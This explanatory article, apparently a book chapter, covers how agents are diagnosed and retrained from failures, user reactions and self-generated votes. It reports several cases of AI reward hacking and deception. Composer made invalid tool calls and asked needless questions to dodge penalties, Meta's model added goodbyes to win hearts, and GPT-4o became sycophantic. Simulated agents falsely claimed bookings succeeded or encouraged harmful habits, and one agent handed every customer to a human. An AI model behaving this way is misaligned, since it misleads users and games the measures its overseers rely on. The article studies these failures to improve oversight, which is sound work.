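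A refund agent is more like an AppWorld program than a Seaquest one, since it cannot see whether a refund was correct. But it can still compare amounts from different sources. A check could recompute the refund from the order time and the written fee, compare it with what the agent promised, and raise an alarm if the customer expects $33 but the payment system records $28. The shop can also watch what share of requests the agent pays, refuses and hands over. A sudden change in these shares doesn't prove a failure, but it can help the shop choose which unflagged conversations to read.

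### Whether the agent was at fault

Many failed runs can't be attributed to the agent. Researchers examined 746 failed runs on *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks. In 141, the harness or environment had crashed before the agent did anything, and in another 79 the trace did not support a confident explanation. They attributed the remaining 526 to the agent. Experts who reviewed failures on another coding benchmark, *RoadmapBench* (2026), also looked for defects in the task itself, such as a requirement missing from the instructions or a test stricter than the instructions.

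*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent. One check is to rerun the agent with one component changed and see whether the failure persists. Suppose the refund agent refuses a valid claim because the order system returned the wrong delivery date. It pays when given the correct date, so the order system needs repair. Training the agent on this case could teach it to distrust correct dates. Causes can also form a chain, which a single label would partly hide. For example, an outdated document may lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which the agent then carries out faithfully.

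Finding the decision that made a run fail is harder still. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), an ordinary model judge that read the whole trace found the right step in 2% to 4% of cases, and a more structured analysis found it in 28% to 31%. On a different benchmark, the method in *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of automatically generated traces and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. At these rates, a loop that relied on such a method to choose which step to edit would edit the wrong one more than half the time.

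These scores measure agreement with labels, which is a questionable standard. A run may have several points where a different action would have saved it, but a label usually names just one. Shortcuts can also score well. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

Canale and Soulis therefore tested diagnoses by acting on them. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, apply product recalls and book damaged stock. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The simulator restores the state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. As a control, the simulator also repeats the agent's original action and lets it continue five times:

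repair score = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The subtraction removes successes the agent would have achieved on a second try anyway. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the shortcut that worked on labels did not work here. A high score means the model found places where one action can rescue the run, which aren't always where the run first went wrong.

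Replaying a run can help separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure, which reading the transcript alone cannot do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something earlier in its run needs this kind of experiment. They also show how a replay can mislead. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each state several times, and compared the copies with the original run. The copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, because they always agreed. The saved states had left out the random-number generator's position, and restoring it too removed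 every difference. The differences did not change the final grade of any run in this test, which used a fixed script instead of a language model.

Replay takes a lot of resources, and an agent can't repeat a conversation with a live customer. Comparing failed and successful runs first can rule out some explanations. The system in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps an explanation only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, and it uses replay when the comparison is inconclusive. In the refund shop, a model attributed complaints to abrupt refusals. If the agent refused just as abruptly in the conversations without complaints, abruptness probably isn't the cause.

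### How CARE inspects a conversation

CARE, which Jiang and colleagues built for the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, confirms failures and finds their causes as part of a live training loop. It trains a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service across seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The new model handles part of the traffic, and CARE uses its failures in the next round of training. An external frontier model inspects the conversations around the clock, so the model in training never evaluates its own conversations.

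Each inspection starts with a fixed batch of conversations. The inspecting model receives the dialogue, the tool calls and their results, the state of the order and the policy that applied. It does not receive existing quality scores or the identity of the model that wrote the replies. This keeps it from marking a conversation as bad just because another system already had.

A screening step then gives each conversation a suspicion score. A low rating or a request for a human can raise the score, but neither is enough to put a conversation in the high-confidence group, which requires a visible defect and evidence that the log can support. Detailed analysis is expensive, so the system divides its capacity among three strata:

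- conversations with high scores and strong evidence, which yield the most failures
- conversations near the screening threshold, which show where the screener is unsure
- conversations with low scores or from rare situations, where new kinds of failure may appear

If the system analysed only the highest scores, it would keep finding the failures that the screener already recognised.

The analysis sets out what the customer wanted, what the agent did or promised, and which rule it broke, if any. It must cite evidence from the log for every conclusion. A separate reviewer then challenges the analysis and judges the conversation bad, expected or inconclusive. A "bad" verdict counts only if the record also identifies a single wrong turn and contains complete evidence. The process is *fail-closed*, meaning that a missing file, a crashed review or an unresolved disagreement never counts as a confirmed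 failure. An external frontier model performs both the analysis and the review, so the two may share blind spots.

Jiang and colleagues describe two refund conversations that show why a complaint is not enough to confirm a failure. In one, a frustrated customer wanted money back for a cancelled order. The agent never gave the refund's status, and it showed an order from a different restaurant. But the lookup tool had returned no order number, and in that case the policy allows the agent only to ask the customer to select the order. The reviewer rejected the first analysis and, after a correction, accepted that the agent had behaved as expected. In the other, the customer named the restaurant twice, but the agent kept returning to an older order from a different restaurant. The reviewer confirmed this as a failure. The two inspections took 26 and 18.5 minutes.

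### Assigning the cause and writing the repair

In the confirmed case, the lookup tool had kept returning the old order too, so the failure alone doesn't show that the model needs training. CARE assigns each confirmed failure to a cause, and only failures of the model go on to training:

| Cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same error recurs with the same context and working tools | Write a repair for training |
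| Policy text or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or contradictory | Revise the text |
| Tool, harness or routing | A call or its data does not match what the component expects | Fix the component |
| Judge | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service and record no verdict |

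Where possible, the system replays the case while changing the model, the policy text or the tools one at a time. If that doesn't isolate the cause, the case stays labeled as "unknown" or as having several causes.

If the earliest error came from a tool, the case goes to the engineers, even if the model also made mistakes later. If it came from the model, CARE finds the first wrong decision and discards everything after it, because a correct agent would never have reached the later turns. Another model (GPT-5.6 Sol) then proposes the smallest repair that corrects the decision. The repair must follow the policy in force at the time and use only what the agent could have known at that moment. In one example, a tool had reported that an order was "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair may delete this claim, but it may not add a status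 that became known only afterwards. A separate verifier checks, among other things, that the original error was the model's and that the repair corrects it, and it rejects the repair if any check fails.

The training method uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives the original input and writes a new decision. The teacher stays fixed during training and receives the same input plus the diagnosis and the verified repair. At each word the student writes, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns to act as if it had received the correction.

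Jiang and colleagues trained the last version on only 280 repairs, and more familiar methods failed on the same data. A model trained to imitate the repaired replies issued tool calls without stopping and failed a one-case preliminary test. A model trained to prefer each repair over the original error became the agent described earlier that immediately hands customers to a human. Imitation had worked in the initial training, which used about fifty times as much data, so the small number of examples probably contributed to the failures. The experiment covers one starting model and one set of repairs.

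### The release gate and its results

A new version must pass a test of 559 simulated cases before it can replace the deployed one. A program compiles the cases from the current policy, and all candidates then face the same set. A simulated customer talks to the agent, while a separate program keeps track of the orders. A refund counts only if that program has executed it, whatever the agent told the customer. The external model then inspects the resulting conversations by the procedure used on live traffic. The gate combines the two results, both in percent:

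score = (simulation accuracy + 100 − confirmed bad-case rate) ÷ 2

The candidate's score must at least equal that of the deployed version. A live comparison with GPT-5.4 and a human decision follow.

| | After initial training | After five rounds | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed bad cases | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Simulation accuracy | 93.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| User satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | – |

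The final lead in satisfaction is not statistically significant, so the new model matched GPT-5.4. This is valuable to Meituan because replacing GPT-5.4 entirely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

The gate lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on the other. In the last round, simulation accuracy fell by 1.07 points while the bad-case rate fell by 2.14, so the score rose even though the new version completed about six fewer cases. In the early rounds, versions that trailed GPT-5.4 by three to eight points still became the starting point for the next round, so the live comparison evidently did not require them to match it.

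### How far CARE's results can be trusted

The confirmed bad-case rate improved more than the other measures, but it also depends most on the inspector, because the same inspection procedure selects the failures for training and measures the result. Jiang and colleagues keep the training and test cases separate, which prevents the model from memorising the test but doesn't correct the inspector's errors. If the inspector always misses a certain kind of error, that error enters neither the training data nor the score. If it marks a kind of acceptable reply as bad, training makes such replies rarer and the score improves. Using an external inspector prevents the model from approving its own mistakes, though the inspector has its own biases.

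A low bad-case rate can also mean that the agent does less. The model that handed over every customer had a rate of 1.88%, slightly below the 1.97% of the version that Meituan deployed, because it made few decisions that could be wrong. The untrained base model completed only 79.0% of the simulated cases, yet its rate of 5.59% was lower than the 6.42% after initial training. The gate works well in the extreme case. The handover model passed so few simulated cases that it scores 56.61, against 96.07 for the deployed version. The gate would be much less effective against a small increase in unnecessary handovers. The rate can also fall if conversations become harder to judge, because inconclusive cases don't count as bad.

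The other two measures support a smaller claim. Simulation accuracy, which depends on what the order system recorded, peaked at 95.3% in the third round and ended the project only about six cases out of 559 above where it started. User satisfaction is measured outside the loop and is the best evidence that the agent improved, since a significant deficit disappeared. Both models ran in the same harness during each comparison, so changes to the harness cannot easily explain this. But in the final period, the new model had fewer than half as many confirmed bad cases as GPT-5.4 in the simulation, yet customers did not rate it measurably higher. The remaining errors may rarely affect ratings, or the inspection may exaggerate the difference.

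Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not reported how well the verdicts match human judgement, how accurate the attribution is or how closely the simulation resembles real conversations. They also did not train a comparison model on unconfirmed flags, or on confirmed failures without attribution. The safeguards address real sources of error, but the results do not show how much of the improvement came from them.

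## Training on the reactions of users

In CARE, user satisfaction stayed outside the training loop, so it could be used to check the inspector's verdicts. Other developers use users' reactions as the reward. These reactions have the advantage of coming from the people the product is meant to serve. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each trained a model this way and published an account of how the model drifted.

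### What each reaction records

| Reaction | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumb, heart, stars) | How a user who chose to respond felt at that moment | Users who stayed silent, and errors that nobody saw |
| Kept edit | A developer had not removed the agent's code by the time of the count | Whether the code is right, and edits the agent never attempted |
| Follow-up complaint | A user who stayed in the conversation wanted something different | Users who gave up, and wrong answers that users believed |
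| Return visit | The user came back | Why the user came back |

Users rarely rate messages. On Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. At that rate, the refund shop would get about ten hearts from its 10,000 weekly conversations. The users who do respond can also have unusual reasons. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied logs from a site where people compare chatbots in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Many of the requests that ended in praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it.

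Tracking which edits users keep requires no extra effort from them. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a developer types, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". The second measure is stricter because developers often accept a suggestion and then delete it. Neither measure would capture a bug that surfaces months later.

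Follow-up messages are plentiful but hard to interpret. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 of them from real chatbot conversations, and it labelled 82% as having no clear feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a complaint, so two systems could label the same message in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as positive because they treat it as a sign of engagement.

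Return visits are the least specific of the four. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. But a customer may also return to the refund shop because the first conversation didn't solve their problem.

Users often mark down replies that are correct but unwelcome. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had objected to a proper refusal, about 0.3% of their 186,000 training examples. Correcting those labels raised the share of test cases in which their reward model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. In the refund shop, where customers often complain about correct refusals, such labels would make up a much larger share of the data.

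Users also overrate replies that flatter them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated answers from a *sycophantic* model, which flatters and agrees with its users, 9% higher in quality than answers from a more neutral model. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

Filtered reactions can still be useful training data. The reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on them did about as well on standard tests as models trained on paid comparisons. On the hardest part of one benchmark, which tests whether style and length distort a reward model's scores, it scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. But a fixed benchmark does not measure how well a reward model works once another model trains against it, which is when the problems at Meta appeared.

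### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later.

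Han and colleagues then used this prediction as one of three rewards for training Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model. The other two rewards came from models trained on expert judgements of helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They varied only the weight on hearts, and tested each of the three resulting versions live on at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
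|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a rise of 28% adds about 280 per million prompts. The 95% interval for the smaller rise runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and it should probably be wider, because it treats all prompts as independent although one user can send many.

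In their introduction, Han and colleagues say the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Under the formula usually used to train such scores, an expert would prefer a reply that scores 0.25 higher than another about 56% of the time. The loss is therefore moderate, but too large to call helpfulness maintained.

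The replies became more cheerful, and the model started to end conversations. It answered one user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day, and it said goodbye repeatedly to another user who typed gibberish. Its typical sign-off was "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The goodbye was an exploitable error because the model could produce it without first having a good conversation.

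However, the additional goodbyes would explain only about two of the 28 percentage points gained, assuming messages containing "bye" remained twice as likely to earn a heart. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some of those users may have been better served, but a count of hearts doesn't measure that. Filtering out "bye" would have removed the most obvious sign of the shift but left most of it in place.

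Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies, which they say does not scale. They favour the version with the lower weight because they saw no repeated goodbyes in it, although its use of "bye" had also nearly tripled. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

### Why a correlation of 0.95 was not enough

Before this training, Han and colleagues tested their predictor on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They compared each version's average predicted score on 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that the predictor could help decide which models to release, alongside other checks.

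Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to get hearts. They differed for the usual reasons, such as new data or better instruction following, and a version that served users better probably also had more conversations that ended in thanks and a goodbye. Among such models, a predictor that responds to goodbyes looks as accurate as one that recognises a satisfied user, so comparing the ten versions could not reveal a reliance on goodbyes. Training a model on the predictor can reveal it, because the model can then raise its score by adding goodbyes without satisfying anyone.

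The predictor still forecast hearts fairly well. Its score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% in the live test, and both forecasts were within the test's margins of error. The weak point was the assumption that hearts indicate good replies, which even a high correlation with hearts cannot test. Han and colleagues also found that the predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a cheerful reply could score equally well whether it was true or false.

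### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's own model for the agent built into its code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that trains Composer on its live users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come almost entirely from the current model. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

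In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two figures also measure the kind of user reaction that the training rewards. If the first figure is a share of the edits made, a model can raise it by attempting only safe edits.

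Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding examples can change what a model learns. On hard tasks, most ordinary attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so an output that training never penalises becomes more likely. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

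In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the change "through monitoring" and altered the reward function to stabilise the rate.

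Unnecessary questions can also come from training on simulated users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks in which a simulated user held back information and the agent had to ask for it. The model then asked needless questions in other conversations. The developers added two graders, one to penalise unnecessary content and one to penalise withheld answers, and weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels. The needless questions became less frequent. At Meta, the heart reward had the opposite effect and led to too few questions. A developer therefore needs to know what the reward favours before treating a rise or fall in questions as a good sign.

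### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

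The update passed its offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than their impressions and released the update.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. But Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy, according to three employees.

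OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the live test looks good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

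OpenAI's case is weaker evidence than Meta's about how training on thumbs ratings affects a model. Han and colleagues at Meta changed only one weight, while OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

The first account also included a promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Four employees told the newspaper that users were more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version, so measuring long-term satisfaction by return visits would not have stopped this update.

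### Harm that users do not see in time

Several of these problems had already appeared in a controlled experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned an error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

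In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the habits. The model learned to encourage those users and responded appropriately to nearly everyone else. It identified them from descriptions of their personality. These descriptions at first implied that the users were gullible, but the effect persisted when that hint was removed.

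The remedies only partly worked. A second model screened the training data and removed conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the agent then discouraged users from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. It did, however, improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

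Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so their results show what training does when some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that question from more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

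The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Approval was again above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. But it was far below average where they had acted on the model's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. The data are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Training can also use rewards other than raw thumbs ratings. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the share of disempowering replies stayed about the same.

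Delaying the rating can help when harm appears later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shop in which a chatbot sees the features of three products and the customer must ask about them. They scored each outcome by what the customer ended up with:

- no purchase scores 0
- a product that lacks the required feature scores −1
- a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

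When simulated customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and the true score rose. The version trained on these delayed ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

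The refund shop could apply this by asking for a rating after the money arrives. A customer who expected $33 and received $28 would then have a reason to complain about the agent's promise. The delay would not help if the shop paid the extra $5, because the customer would still be happy.

### Whether real users make hacking harder to hide

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and Composer's two hacks arose where that assumption failed.

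Users may well have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the model could not learn from that annoyance. Users had little reason to complain about the clarifying questions, since each one could look reasonable on its own. The problem was only visible in aggregate, and the engineers caught it by monitoring Composer's behaviour, including how often it edited code. Meta's experience is stronger evidence against the argument, because users gave the most hearts to the version with the most obvious hack.

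The GPT-4o update is further evidence. Users in a small live test had seemed to like the model, but within days of its full release, user feedback helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong. Written complaints from the much larger public probably contained information that the test group's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not.

Live training gives engineers real behaviour to monitor, which a simulation can only approximate. They still have to choose what to measure, and the measure should not be part of the reward. The refund shop could track the share of requests that its agent hands over, but it could not tell from that figure whether the agent misleads one customer in fifty, as the therapy chatbot did. To find out, the shop would have to break its figures down by type of customer and read conversations from small groups as well as large ones.

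## Training on the model's own agreement and confidence

An engineer who wants to avoid the biases of user ratings can take the training signal from the model itself. The reward then depends on how often the model's answers to the same question agree, or on how confident the model was when it wrote them. Most experiments use mathematics problems because a program can easily compare two final answers. Researchers also have the true answers, so they can withhold them during training and use them afterwards to check what the model learned.

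### Rewarding the most common answer

The *majority-vote reward* works in four steps:

1. Sample several outputs for the same question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every output with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the weights, then repeat with the new model.

Suppose a customer of the refund shop cancelled late, so the correct refund is $28. The model gets $28 in 40% of its runs. In 45% it overlooks the fee and gets $33, and in the other 15% it gets other amounts. In a typical sample of 20 runs, nine give $33, eight give $28 and three give something else. The mean reward is 0.45, so each $33 run gets an advantage of about +1.11. Every other run, including the eight correct ones, gets about −0.90.

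He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how such updates change the model's answers. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, a complete update changes it to:

new p = (p × k) ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

The factor *k* is greater than 1, and it is larger when the training set-up allows bigger changes to the model. One real training step covers only part of this distance. With *k* at 1.5, an arbitrary value, and $33 winning every vote, the refund question develops as follows:

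| Complete updates | $33 (wrong) | $28 (right) | Other amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 32.7% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 25.6% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The wrong answer's lead grows from 5 points to 22 after one update and to 96 after ten. In practice, $28 would win some votes by chance, and a few early wins could put it in the lead, but on average the leading answer gains. Youden's J for this question is −0.75, because the vote rejects every right answer and approves three quarters of the wrong ones.

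If the model had started with $28 at 45% and $33 at 40%, the same arithmetic would have raised the right answer to 97.9%, and J would be 1. The formula does not use the correct answer, so the outcome on a single question depends on which answer the model favoured at the start.

### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards do not need a vote. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. One common version rewards low *entropy*, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

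entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all options)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain. If we count the other amounts in the refund table as one option, entropy falls from about 1.01 at the start to 0.11 after ten updates. A reward for low entropy therefore favours the same change as a reward for agreement. He et al. show that several confidence and voting rewards share a mechanism they call *sharpening*, in which training makes the model more certain of what it already preferred.

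They also observed this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### The gains from test-time training

Training on a model's own votes can still produce large improvements. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without showing them the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 outputs per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the update.

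| Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 30.8% | 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model came close to a version that Zuo and colleagues trained on the true answers to the same test questions.

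Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish and format an answer. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty was evidently not its main obstacle. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of those problems. As described earlier, a reward that ignored the answer also produced a large gain for Qwen models on MATH-500.

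Formatting may not explain the whole improvement. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. If training had only made the model converge on its original majority answer to each question, its average accuracy could not have been higher than that of the original vote.

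Zuo and colleagues call their explanation a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong and the model's other wrong answers are scattered, most outputs don't match the majority answer, so they correctly receive 0. Suppose 20 outputs contain one right answer, three copies of the same wrong answer and 16 other wrong answers that are all different. The three copies are wrongly rewarded and the right answer wrongly receives 0, but the other 16 rewards are correct.

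But the only outputs rewarded in this example are wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, no right answer earns a reward, so J for that question is negative no matter how many individual rewards are correct. The high reward accuracy therefore cannot explain how the model improves on such questions, and the improvement must come from training on other questions.

### How the training collapses

The gains often do not last. He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, one rewarded for matching the majority vote and the other for matching the true answers. On three benchmarks, the vote-trained copy at first matched or beat the other. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, across many settings and five kinds of reward. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes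 through the data.

How the runs failed depended on the reward. One reward was the probability of the whole output, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token output scores 0.35 and a hundred-token output scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Runs degraded more slowly with majority voting and with *self-certainty*, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from being equal.

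Voting has its own extreme failure, in which the model gives the same answer to every question. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and counted the different final answers in each batch of 128 questions. As accuracy collapsed, the number of different answers dropped sharply, until whole batches, and even different batches, received the same answer.

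Ye and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all questions share some of the weights that determine the final answer. If "12" wins more votes than other answers, training makes it slightly more likely on every question, including those where it is wrong, so it then wins more votes. Once all outputs for a question agree, every advantage is zero, so training on that question no longer corrects the model. They prove that this state is stable for a simplified model of the final answer, but not that every run must reach it.

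The shortcut is only lightly penalized because the usual penalty for moving away from the original model adds up over the tokens, so changing a short answer adds less penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that the answer tokens moved away from the original model much faster than the reasoning did.

This also happens outside mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote. The model improved for a while but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. In the paper's comparison, voting improved only models with specialised mathematical training.

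Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested five models on six benchmarks and reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak. Plain majority voting raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. An entropy reward collapsed in 11. In one of the largest losses, voting reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 10.9%.

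### What predicts collapse, and why small sets are safer

He and colleagues found that the timing of the collapse depends mostly on how well the model's confidence matches correctness before training. They trained seven models by majority vote until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, and called the number of steps this took the *Model Collapse Step*. It ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, so an engineer could use the step count to choose a model for training, with less than a fifth of the tokens usually needed. They define the step by reward accuracy, which is measured against true answers, although they say the method needs none.

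Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 problems did not lead to collapse, but training on 512 or more did. Training on the 40 problems of an AMC test was also stable. He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, whereas fitting a large set changes its general behaviour. After training on 32 problems, the model had moved about half as far from the original as after training on 512.

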